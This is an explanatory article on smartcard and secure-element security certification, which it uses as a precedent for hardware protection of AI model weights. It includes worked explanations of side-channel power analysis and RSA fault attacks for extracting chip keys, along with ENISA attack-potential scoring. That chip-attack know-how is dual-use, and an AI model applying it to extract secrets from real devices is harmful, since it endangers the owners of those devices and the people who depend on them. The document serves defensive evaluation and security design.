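# Smartcard and secure-element certification as a precedent for hardware protection of AI model weights

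## What has to be protected, and what a security certificate says

Smartcard certification assesses how hard it is to get the secrets out of a small chip. The manufacturer gives samples to a licensed laboratory, the laboratory attacks them, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Chips for bank cards, passports and identity cards go through this before sale. People who secure artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a related problem, because the most valuable part of such a system is a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, which is used on machines that other people may run or even own.

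### Model weights

The numbers in that file are the model's weights, a term that RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) uses for every parameter a model learns in training. Running the trained model, called inference, consists largely of multiplying those parameters by numbers that represent the user's input. In mid-2025 the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

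Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids the training cost but still needs computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights.

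The theft is also permanent. A bank that learns of a compromised card can cancel it and issue another, leaving the stolen key worth little, but the owner of stolen weights cannot cancel them. A copy runs on any suitable computer, without the owner's monitoring or restrictions, and the thief can make more copies. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, based on press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The owner may not even find out, because a skilled intruder can copy the file and leave the original unchanged, as Kevin Townsend pointed out in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*.

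Weights are a single object, which helps the defender because they can, at least in principle, be kept inside protected hardware. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can be passed on in a short conversation. Hardware cannot contain that know-how.

A box that holds the weights themselves would have to be large, because a trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte. A smartcard chip stores between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes, so storing the weights would take several hundred thousand of the largest chips. One chip can easily hold the weights' decryption key, which is 32 bytes long for common ciphers.

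A large model file delays a thief who has to send it over a slow connection. In one of RAND's examples, a server can send out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte would take about 285 years. The real margin is smaller, because models still perform decently when engineers round each weight to four bits, which halves the terabyte, and because part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises setting such limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size.

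Encryption protects the model's weights on disk and on the network, but they are normally decrypted for use because the model's multiplications need the actual values. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) identifies two places where data is unencrypted during computation: the compute cores of the accelerator (the graphics processor or similar chip that does the model's arithmetic) and the accelerator's memory. It is possible to compute on numbers that stay encrypted throughout, but this is very slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.2 tokens per second for one such system, THOR, so a hundred-word answer would take about eleven minutes. For now, then, anyone who serves a large model to users has unencrypted weights in a chip.

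### Who might take them

How well those plaintext weights are protected depends on where the attacker stands, and three positions matter for hardware.

A remote intruder enters over the network, through a software flaw or a stolen password, and never touches the machine. Patching, monitoring and limiting network connections all defend against this attacker.

Anyone using an administrator account on the host machine controls its operating system, whether they hold the account as part of their job or have broken into it. On an ordinary server, that control is enough to read the machine's memory. Cohere's *Security Model*, the AI company's description of one of its hosted services, states that without special hardware, the party operating the host can read anything in the host's memory.

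Someone with physical access to the hardware can open the case, attach probes to the wiring, disturb the power supply or take the machine to a workshop. That person may be a thief, a data-centre technician or a customer. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, publishes a design in which a company runs a model on its own premises while the model's provider keeps exclusive control of the weights. In that design, the customer is the administrator and also has physical access to the hardware.

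Card chips are designed to resist attackers who physically hold them, because a bank hands its chips to strangers and has to assume that some of them will take the chips apart. By contrast, Thiergart and colleagues note that the commercial threat models for AI accelerators exclude physical attacks.

### The protective hardware

Several kinds of device keep secrets from one or more of these attackers.

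A *secure element* is a small tamper-resistant chip, such as those in bank cards, passports and phones, that stores keys and computes with them. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016), a tutorial from the French security agency ANSSI, lists the usual contents: a processor, several memories, circuits dedicated to cryptography, and sensors that react to light or sudden disturbances.

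A *hardware security module* (HSM) does the same job on a larger scale, typically in a data centre. It keeps keys inside a tamper-protected device and signs or decrypts on request, so people can use a key without ever possessing it.

An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a part of an ordinary processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operating system and administrators. It protects whole programs, whereas an HSM protects keys. A *confidential-computing GPU* extends this isolation to a graphics processor's memory and computation.

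*Attestation* is a signed statement by hardware of what it is and what software it has loaded. A model's owner can check the statement remotely and only then release the key to the weights.

A device's *root of trust* is the component that must work correctly for any of its other security checks to be reliable. For attestation, it includes the signing key in the hardware. If that key leaks, an attacker can forge the attestation statement, and the owner will send the weights to a machine that is not a real enclave.

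### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights, based on which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary modern devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All encryption keys in a key management system |
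| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Separate machines for weights and their keys |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Enclaves that resist physical attack; hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights only on a fully isolated network or inside an HSM-like device |

The levels rest on interviews with about thirty experts, who agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The higher levels are therefore informed opinion, and nobody has measured them the way a laboratory measures a chip. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were the right next step for protecting weights in use, even though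 in mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for production and its GPU versions had no protection against physical attack.

For models in public use at SL5, RAND called not only for enclaves but also for a new device that would do for weights what an HSM does for keys. It would store the weights inside a tamper-proof enclosure and answer requests for inference and limited fine-tuning (further training on new material), but it would have no function for outputting the weights. The hardware would enforce these limits, so a valid signature would not be enough for malicious software to lift them.

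RAND knew of no existing device of this kind, and thought the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and deploy. It also asked that the enclosure meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules. This must be a mistake, because the standard has only four levels. RAND added that meeting the standard might not be enough and that builders should seek guidance from national security agencies, so it gave no usable way to test the device.

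Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, has since proposed a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, with hardware security among its main parts. An industry task force has written the draft SL5 standard already mentioned, to make that level attainable by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators can build SL5 facilities for running models today, using proven technologies such as data diodes, which pass information in only one direction. Because such sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. This approach relies on the whole facility, whereas the 2024 proposal relied on a device. It does little for a provider whose weights have to run on a customer's premises or in a rented data centre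 that the provider does not control.

### What a certificate claims

Smartcard chips have the most developed testing regime of any hardware that must protect itself while in an attacker's possession. The regime uses the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products and national bodies certify them.

Each evaluation has three parties. The *developer* makes the product and states what it is supposed to withstand. An accredited *laboratory* receives the design documents and samples, looks for vulnerabilities, attempts attacks and writes a technical report. The *certification body*, often a government agency, uses that report to check every step of the evaluation and issues the certificate. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, points out that the public sees the developer's claims and a certification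 report, while the laboratory's technical report stays private. A buyer can therefore learn what the laboratory concluded but usually cannot retrace how it reached that conclusion.

Two documents define what the laboratory has to examine. A *Protection Profile* is a published set of security requirements for a class of products, often written by the people who will buy them. For example, in December 2025 the Japanese certification body, IPA (2025), certified a profile for the second version of the country's Personal Number Card. A public agency had written the profile, and a private laboratory had evaluated it. A *Security Target* is the developer's own document about one product. It states the developer's claims about the product and assumptions about its surroundings, and it defines the *target of evaluation*, the exact product, version and configuration that the certificate covers. The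 laboratory examines only what the Security Target covers.

The *evaluation assurance level*, or EAL, is the best-known figure on a certificate and the easiest to misread. It runs from 1 ("functionally tested") to 7 ("formally verified design and tested"), and Lomne describes it as a rating of the depth and rigour of the evaluation. Five of the six classes of requirement behind the number concern whether the product conforms to its description, using evidence such as its design papers, its manuals and the developer's own tests. The sixth, vulnerability assessment, covers whether an attacker can break the product. Standard EAL4 sets that class at a middling grade, AVA_VAN.3. Card chips commonly carry "EAL4+" or "EAL5+", where the plus sign means that the developer has raised at least one requirement above the standard package. In the Japanese profile, one of the raised requirements is AVA_VAN.5,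 the highest grade, under which the product must withstand attackers of high attack potential, which laboratories score on a points scale. Two products at level 4 can therefore have been tested against attackers of very different potential.

A low EAL can mislead in the same way. sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable collection of certificates, has two entries dated 1 June 2026, one for an identity-card application at EAL4+ and one for a Juniper network-switch operating system at EAL1. Much of the gap comes from differences in national practice. The United States, where Juniper obtained its certificate, no longer grades products by EAL. Patel explains that it instead evaluates every product in a category against exactly the requirements of the same Protection Profile.

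The card entry also shows how narrow one certificate is. Its title names version 3 of the application, in one configuration, on one chip platform with a given code number. According to Patel, the certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined this version, in this configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. The product may still have vulnerabilities. The certificate does not cover features outside the boundary the developer drew, a product that the buyer sets up differently, or the next software version.

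Assumptions further narrow what a certificate covers. A developer may assign a security function to the product's surroundings, and the laboratory then takes that function as given. For protecting weights, these assumptions are the part of a Security Target to read first. If they include a guarded building, the certificate can be sound and still provide no evidence that the product would resist someone who has the hardware.

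Many developers of card chips have long accepted demanding evaluations. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) counted 5,394 Common Criteria certificates up to November 2023. Smartcards and related chips made up 32% of them, and 97% of these were certified at EAL4 or higher. About half of all active certificates reached EAL4, and 72% of those were for smartcards. The smartcard category's share of all certificates has hardly changed since, at 32.8% in 2026 according to sec-certs. These figures measure how deeply products were examined, not how well they resist attack, but they show that most deep evaluation under the Common Criteria is of card chips.

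A card chip is small, has a few functions and holds a few kilobytes of secrets, while the hardware that runs a large model is a set of processors that holds a terabyte of secrets and runs software that changes often. It is an open question whether laboratories can produce the same kind of evidence for this larger system: a fixed boundary, claims that include physical attack, and a record of how much effort the easiest successful attack would take.

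## How card chips are attacked and what they must withstand

An attacker trying to extract a card chip's secrets can buy more cards of the same type, run each one as often as they like, and destroy some to learn how the rest work. They can open the chip, measure it from outside, or make it malfunction.

### Opening the chip

In an invasive attack, the attacker first takes the chip off its carrier. They strip the circuit layer by layer with acid, plasma or grinding, photograph each layer, and use image processing to work out what the wiring does. On another sample of the chip, they can place fine needles on a wire that carries secret data and read the signal with an oscilloscope. They can also use a focused ion beam to cut a wire inside the chip or add a new one.

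*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes several uses for this access, including reading a key directly from an internal signal or memory cell and disconnecting a security feature to make a different attack easier. Because such attacks act on the hardware, they often work regardless of the chip's software and any countermeasures it includes.

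### Measuring it from outside

Side-channel analysis can leave the chip intact. A chip's computing time, power consumption and electromagnetic emission vary slightly with the data it processes. An attacker can record the power consumption with little more than a digital oscilloscope and a resistor in series with the chip. Sometimes one recording is enough to reveal the key, for instance when a simple implementation of the RSA cryptosystem does an extra multiplication for every key bit that is 1. Differential power analysis uses statistics over many recordings and can find differences far too small to see in any one of them.

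Take the standard cipher AES with a 16-byte key. In its first steps, AES combines each input byte *x* with one key byte *k* by XOR (a bitwise operation that gives 1 where the two bits differ) and replaces the result with an entry from a fixed public table, *S*. Many chips draw slightly more power when the value they handle contains more 1 bits. The number of 1 bits in a value is its Hamming weight, HW, so the attacker can predict the relative power for any guess at the key byte:

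h = HW(S(x ⊕ k))

There are only 256 possible guesses. For each one, the attacker calculates h for all the inputs he has recorded and correlates these predictions with the measured power, t:

r = Σ(h − mean h)(t − mean t) / √[Σ(h − mean h)² × Σ(t − mean t)²]

Suppose the true key byte is 43, and the oscilloscope shows 20 millivolts plus 2 millivolts for each bit that is 1, with up to half a millivolt of noise. The table shows five invented measurements and the predictions for four of the 256 guesses.

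| Input byte | Measured (mV) | Guess 43 | Guess 42 | Guess 0 | Guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 28.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 33.8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 17 | 22.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.997** | **0.88** | **0.46** | **−0.14** |

For guess 43, the sums give a correlation of 38.7 / √(20 × 75.4), or 0.997. Guess 42 also scores high by chance, because five measurements are too few to separate 256 candidates reliably. With more measurements, the correlations for wrong guesses shrink towards zero and the correct guess stands out. On a real chip, the rest of the circuit adds much more noise, so the attacker records many more encryptions. He also does not know exactly when the table lookup happens, so he repeats the calculation for every instant of the recording.

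The attack is powerful because it lets the attacker guess each byte of the key separately. A 16-byte key takes 4,096 guesses, 256 for each byte, whereas trying whole keys could take up to 2¹²⁸. The attack doesn't have to recover every byte, since the attacker can find the last few by trying all the combinations.

Counting 1 bits is only a rough model of how a chip leaks. In a *profiled* attack, the attacker first measures another chip of the same type, whose key he knows, to learn how that type actually leaks. ENISA warns that profiled attacks using machine learning can defeat implementations that withstand unprofiled ones. It also warns that a chip protected against power analysis may still be vulnerable to measurement with a small antenna held over one part of the circuit, where the emissions can differ considerably from the total power draw.

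### Making it fail

Fault injection means disturbing the chip so that it computes something wrong. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2018) explains the most common mechanism. A circuit must finish each step before the next tick of its clock. If an attacker shortens one clock cycle, or lowers the supply voltage so that the circuit slows down, the chip stores a value before the circuit has finished computing it. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers also cause errors, and can be aimed at one part of the chip. With any of these methods, the attacker varies the timing and strength of the disturbance until a useful error appears.

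An error useful to an attacker might make the processor skip an instruction or invert a test, so that it accepts a wrong PIN. ENISA notes that corrupting the chip's final reply is easy but generally useless, because a poor connection can do the same.

A single faulty signature can reveal an entire RSA private key. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. To save time, many chips calculate a signature in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and combine them. If a fault spoils only the half modulo q, the signature is still correct modulo p. The attacker raises the faulty signature to the public exponent and subtracts the message. The result is divisible by p but not by q, so its greatest common divisor with N is p.

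For example, let N be 55 (5 × 11), the public exponent 3 and the message 2. The correct signature is 18, and a fault in the half modulo 11 can change it to 8. The attacker then computes 8³ − 2 = 510, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5, a prime factor of N. Computers find such divisors quickly even for numbers of realistic size. Against ciphers such as AES, the attacker compares correct and faulty outputs of the same encryption and uses the differences to narrow down the key.

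An attacker usually has to be next to a card's chip to attack it. This is not always true of larger computers. Yuce and colleagues describe how malicious software can cause faults in a target on the same hardware by pushing that hardware outside its normal operating conditions.

### The defences and their costs

Chip designers have specific defences against each family of attack, and all of them take up space, time or effort.

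| Attack | Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the chip | Shield: a mesh of fine wires over the circuit, which the chip checks for breaks | Metal layers that could carry other wiring, and power to check the mesh |
| Opening the chip | Encrypted memories and buses, so that a needle picks up only scrambled data | Extra circuitry, and a delay on memory accesses |
| Measuring from outside | Masking: splitting each secret into random shares | At least double the work, a supply of random numbers and much design effort |
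| Making it fail | Sensors for voltage, clock frequency, temperature and light | Little area, but careful calibration and a narrower operating range |
| Making it fail | Computing twice and comparing the results | About twice the time or twice the circuitry |

Masking defeats the attack in the worked example. To handle a secret byte s, the chip draws a random byte r and processes r and s ⊕ r separately. Each share alone is random, so the power drawn while the chip handles it does not depend on s, and the correlation disappears even for the correct guess. The attacker then has to combine measurements of both shares, which also combines their noise, so he needs many more recordings. More shares make the attack harder, but they also add quickly to the chip's work. With n shares, the simplest operations take n times the work, while multiplying two masked values takes n² partial products. Masking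 is also easy to get wrong, because transient signals in the circuit can recombine the shares and leak the secret.

A card chip masks a few cryptographic operations on short keys, but masking a model's weights the whole time it runs would at least double most of the arithmetic.

Duplication can take less computation if the designer uses the structure of the calculation. For example, before releasing an RSA signature, a chip can check it with the public exponent, which is usually small. In the example, 8³ leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55, but the message was 2, so the chip would withhold the signature. An attacker may respond with a second fault that skips the check.

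Voltage and temperature sensors narrow the range in which a chip can operate. Circuits usually work somewhat beyond their specified limits, but the chip has to stop before it reaches conditions in which errors are possible. A threshold that is too tight makes the card fail in poor readers, while one that is too loose may let an attacker cause errors without triggering the sensor.

The defences also depend on one another. Masking is only as good as the random numbers it uses, and according to ENISA, shield checks, sensor tests and memory encryption may also rely on them. An attacker who can force the random number generator to output a constant may therefore disable several protections at once. Laboratories test the whole chip partly because they could miss this kind of failure if they examined each defence separately.

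### The written requirement

The *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025), registered as BSI-CC-PP-0084, sets common requirements for card chips based on these attacks. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) registered and certified the profile. The chip and card companies Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales wrote the current version, so much of the industry set its own requirements, whereas a public agency produced the profile for the Japanese identity card. BSI's certificate confirms only that the profile is sound as a specification. A separate evaluation determines whether a given chip meets it.

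The profile requires chips to protect three kinds of asset: the data the finished card stores and processes, the software that runs on the chip, and the security services the chip provides to that software. Random number generation is the only service every chip must offer. The table below lists seven threats and the requirements that counter each one. Its codes are the standard Common Criteria names.

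| Threat | What the attacker does | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent leakage | Measures power, timing or emissions in normal use | Protect data moving between memories, processor and coprocessors (FDP_ITT.1, FPT_ITT.1, FDP_IFC.1) |
| Forced leakage | Causes leakage with a fault or a circuit change | The requirements on leakage, malfunction and physical attack combined |
| Physical probing | Measures signals inside the chip | Resist physical attack (FPT_PHP.3); keep stored data confidential (FDP_SDC.1) |
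| Malfunction | Applies abnormal voltage, clock signals, temperature or light | Work correctly within set limits (FRU_FLT.2) and enter a secure state outside them (FPT_FLS.1) |
| Physical manipulation | Alters circuits or memory contents | Resist physical attack (FPT_PHP.3); detect errors in stored data (FDP_SDI.2) |
| Abuse of functionality | Uses factory test functions after delivery | Limit what those functions can do and when they are available (FMT_LIM.1, FMT_LIM.2) |
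| Weak random numbers | Predicts the generator's output | Use a physical noise source and meet a stated quality measure (FCS_RNG.1) |

Factory test functions are on the list because they give deep access to the chip, which manufacturers need to check new ones. An attacker who switches test mode back on may be able to read out the memory without a needle or a laser.

Cards have no power most of the time, and an unpowered chip cannot detect someone grinding it down or erase its keys in response. BSI acknowledges that even a powered chip cannot detect attacks on all its parts. The profile therefore requires permanent protection against physical attack, meaning a design that is hard to analyse or alter at any time. Ordinary functional tests cannot easily show that a chip has this property, so the manufacturer must also supply evidence, such as the chip's layout, for checking.

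None of these requirements prescribes a particular mesh or masking scheme. A designer may choose any mechanism, and the laboratory then tries to defeat it. Most of the profile's force therefore comes from its minimum assurance package, which is EAL4 with three additions:

- AVA_VAN.5 requires an independent search for vulnerabilities, with access to the complete chip design, followed by penetration tests at the level of an attacker with high attack potential.
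- ALC_DVS.2 requires evidence that security at the development and production sites is sufficient. Design files, photomasks and even scrap chips could help an attacker, so the manufacturer has to control access to them or destroy them.
- ALC_FLR.2 requires a procedure for handling reported flaws. It is new in the current version.

That version is the successor written for the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, and it is in force. BSI (2026) certified it on 25 February 2026, and the certificate is valid until February 2036. It replaces three optional packages of cryptography requirements with one general package and adds an optional package for controlling access to areas of memory. It keeps the threats and the AVA_VAN.5 requirement. Developers must now list the third-party components in their product, and the laboratory must search public sources for known weaknesses in them.

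In mid-2026, sec-certs' *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages* still listed the 2014 version as active, and chips certified against it remain on the market. According to BSI, a product's certificate does not necessarily end when the profile it refers to expires.

### One certified chip

One such certificate covers an Infineon smartcard controller. BSI (2025) certified the controller on 5 August 2025, under the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria but against the 2014 profile, after the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik had evaluated it. The certificate's title lists eleven product identifiers, all for the same hardware with different functions blocked.

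The evaluation covered the chip's hardware, its start-up and management firmware, an optional loader for installing software, and optional libraries for RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography, AES and other functions. The hardware includes two processors and a unit that encrypts and decrypts memory contents. The evaluation excluded three software components that Infineon may deliver with the chip, including a mathematical "toolbox" library. A card developer who uses the toolbox relies on code outside the evaluation, even though it may arrive with certified code.

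The chip as a whole reached EAL5 with additions that include AVA_VAN.5, and one part of its security functions reached EAL6 with one addition. Its previous certificate was EAL6+ overall. BSI describes the change as part of the move to the 2022 edition. The chip must still withstand attackers of high attack potential, as it did before, because EAL6 already includes AVA_VAN.5.

BSI did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, but it marked the ones that offer less than 120 bits of security, including every listed use of the old Triple DES cipher. The laboratory can therefore find no exploitable leaks in a chip's implementation of an algorithm that is no longer a good choice for a new system.

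In the penetration tests, no attack of high potential succeeded, but this result holds only if the card's software applies all the measures that Infineon requires. The software must implement the security advice in eighteen guidance documents, including the manuals for the chip's optional libraries. BSI notes that the chip implements some security measures only partly, so the software developer has to complete them, sometimes with a simple setting and sometimes with more complex changes to the library code.

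The developer must also handle keys properly, because the chip cannot check whether a program should output one. According to the profile, a chip cannot prevent malicious software running on it from disclosing or changing the card's data. The company that assembles the card must either protect the keys for the software loader or permanently disable the loader.

TÜV Informationstechnik could not check any of this for a particular bank card or passport, because it tested the chip as a platform for software that others would write. Whoever evaluates the finished card has to check whether its software correctly implements the required measures, using a report that the chip's evaluation produced for that purpose.

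## How laboratories score an attack

The Infineon chip had to withstand "high attack potential", a level defined in points. When a laboratory finds an attack that works, it gives the attack points for the time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment it needs. A product passes AVA_VAN.5 only if every attack the laboratory finds scores at least 31.

The points come from ENISA's guide for smartcards and similar devices, which a group of industry and government experts maintains. Version 2, dated February 2025, is now legally binding, although it still carries a notice that it is not yet so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added it to the required documents of the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Version 2 applies to certifications begun from 29 December 2025, while those already under way may keep to the earlier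 version. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), the guide's download page, lists version 2 as the one in force.

### Devising an attack and repeating it

An attack usually takes much more effort the first time than the second. The first attacker has to find the weakness, set up the equipment and work out where and when to strike, but can then write all of this down for others.

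ENISA divides every attack into two phases. *Identification* is the effort needed to devise the attack and show that it works on the product. It ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. *Exploitation* is the effort needed to repeat the attack on another sample of the product by following the script. In a fault attack, for example, the first attacker may spend weeks finding the right spot on the chip and the right instant for the pulse, while the second reads both from the script.

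The guide assumes that the second attacker is a different person who receives everything the first one learned. This is a worst case, because competing criminal groups may not share their methods. The assumption becomes realistic once somebody publishes the script online. The final score is the sum of the points for the two phases.

The laboratory scores the whole attack, from preparation to when the attacker obtains something of value. If an experiment reveals only some bytes of a key, the laboratory has to consider how an attacker would get the rest. It doesn't score each step and add the results. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a companion guide for larger devices such as payment terminals and HSMs, explains that adding the scores would count the same tools and expertise several times.

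### The points

The card guide scores five factors in both phases, and a sixth, open samples, in identification only.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
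| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted (shared under contract) | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive (particular teams only) | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (strict need to know) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
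| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several kinds of bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

On the expertise scale, a proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings that a manual describes, while an expert can devise a new attack or rework a known one for a new target. Someone who can operate a very demanding machine, such as a focused ion beam, also counts as an expert, even if the attack is well known.

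The score for knowledge of the design depends on how closely the developer guards that knowledge. Restricted information is shared with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays within particular teams. Critical information is limited to people who strictly need it and is kept behind strong physical and electronic protection. Only a few individuals know critical+ information, which may be unreadable without the developer's own tools. The laboratory and the certification body may see such material without lowering its class. The script passes on whatever the first attacker had to know, so that knowledge earns no further points in exploitation, and the right-hand column for this factor seldom matters.

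Laboratories class equipment mainly by its purchase price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, including a simple oscilloscope, a workstation for voltage glitches and a high-end graphics card. Equipment from €10,000 to €200,000 is specialised, which covers most laser, electromagnetic and microprobing workstations. Anything above €200,000 is bespoke, such as the best focused ion beams and electron microscopes. A laboratory may reconsider the class of a machine if attackers can rent it.

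A chip's package can also add up to 2 points to an attack's score in identification and 4 in exploitation, if the developer claims the package as part of the product and it is hard to remove without destroying the chip.

The laboratory uses the total to determine which attackers the product resists. The last column matches each level to the grades in *CEM:2022* (2022), the general evaluation method for the Common Criteria standard.

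| Lowest score among the attacks found | Product resists attackers of | Highest grade it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic potential | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate potential | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High potential | AVA_VAN.5 |

A product can pass AVA_VAN.5 even though the laboratory knows how to break it. If the attack scores 31 or more, the laboratory classifies the weakness as a *residual vulnerability* under the Common Criteria method and records it in its technical report. That report stays private, so the buyer may never learn what the attack was or how far above 31 it scored.

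### An invented attack

The following attack is invented to show the arithmetic. An expert wants the AES key from a card whose chip masks its computation. He has a manual that the manufacturer gives its customers under a non-disclosure agreement, a few cards and a specialised measuring station. After six weeks he finds a way to defeat the masking by combining his measurements, and writes a script. A technician with the same kind of station then follows the script and extracts the key from another card in four days.

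| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month | 5 | Under a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted | 2 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **15** | | **10** |

The sum is 25, which means the chip resists attackers of moderate potential. This attack would not stop it from passing AVA_VAN.4, but the chip fails AVA_VAN.5 by six points.

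Now suppose the attack works only if the expert has the chip's detailed layout, which the manufacturer guards as critical information, and both attackers need a purpose-built station costing more than €200,000. The score for knowledge of the design rises from 2 points to 6, and the score for equipment rises from 3 to 5 in identification and from 4 to 6 in exploitation. The new total is 33, so the chip passes. Either change alone would have raised the total only to 29.

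Six of the 33 points depend on the secrecy of the layout. If the layout became public, the same attack would score 27 and the chip would fail. Keeping a design secret can therefore earn a manufacturer as many points as a better defence. The laboratory can't credit a secret that the manufacturer doesn't protect, so the required evidence about security at development and production sites (ALC_DVS.2) directly affects the score.

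Scores in this range occur in practice. Thiebeauld (2015) gave a worked rating for the extraction of an AES key from a secure element by statistical analysis of measurements. The rating assumed less than a month of an expert's time to devise the attack, less than a day of a proficient attacker's time to repeat it, specialised equipment and critical knowledge of the design. The total was 26, or 20 without the points for critical knowledge. Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, described an attack around the 31-point limit as one that takes more than six months to devise and requires specialised or bespoke equipment and an expert both to devise and to repeat it.

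### One secret in every device

These totals all assume that the second attacker still has work to do. If the first attacker extracts a master key that every device of the type shares, the script can include that key. Under ENISA's general rule, exploitation then adds no points.

If the key in the original invented attack were common to all the cards, the score would fall from 25 to 15, too low for any rating. The harder version would fall from 33 to 21, far short of 31. Without open samples or a difficult package, identification can add at most 32 points, so a chip with a shared master key could reach 31 only if identification required nearly the highest level of every factor, for example more than four months, experts in several fields, critical+ knowledge, several kinds of bespoke equipment and dozens of samples.

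The master-key rule is a strong reason for card designers to give each card its own keys. A model's owner can give each machine a different decryption key, but the decrypted weights are the same on every machine running that model. A thief who extracts them once doesn't need to attack a second machine. By the rule's logic, a laboratory would score only the work of devising and demonstrating the theft.

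### When an attack is not practical

The guide calls an attack *not practical* if it takes so long, or needs so many samples, that it would be of no use to anyone. This rating on a single factor is enough for the product to pass against that attack, regardless of the points for the other factors.

The time limit for a practical attack depends on what the attacker would gain. ENISA contrasts two cards. The first belongs to an online system, holds only its own keys and is blocked within days of being reported lost. An attack that takes a week to extract its keys is not practical, because the keys are worthless by then. The second card contains keys that the whole system uses. Those keys remain useful after the card is blocked, so an attack on it may succeed even if it takes a year. Where the laboratory needs a general limit, the guide suggests three to five years, roughly the time after which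 issuers replace a generation of cards, but it describes case-by-case decisions as preferable.

Model weights are much more like the second card, because their owner cannot cancel them. The time limit would then depend on how long a stolen model stays valuable, which may be hard to predict during an evaluation.

For samples, the limit depends on *n*, the number of units the manufacturer expects to make. An attack is not practical from the following number of samples upwards, rounded down:

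- identification: the smaller of 2,000 and n / (1 + (log n)²)
- exploitation: the smaller of 500 and n / (1 + (log n)³)

The logarithms are to base 10. The limits are 1,025 and 248 samples for a production run of 20,000, and would be 100 and 35 for a run of 1,000. An attack that destroys many devices is therefore more likely to count as impractical against a product made in small numbers.

### The laboratory's work

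ENISA expects a laboratory to spend about three person-months testing a new chip, after it has searched the design for possible vulnerabilities. For software on a certified chip, the figure is one to three person-months. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it explains why to the certification body.

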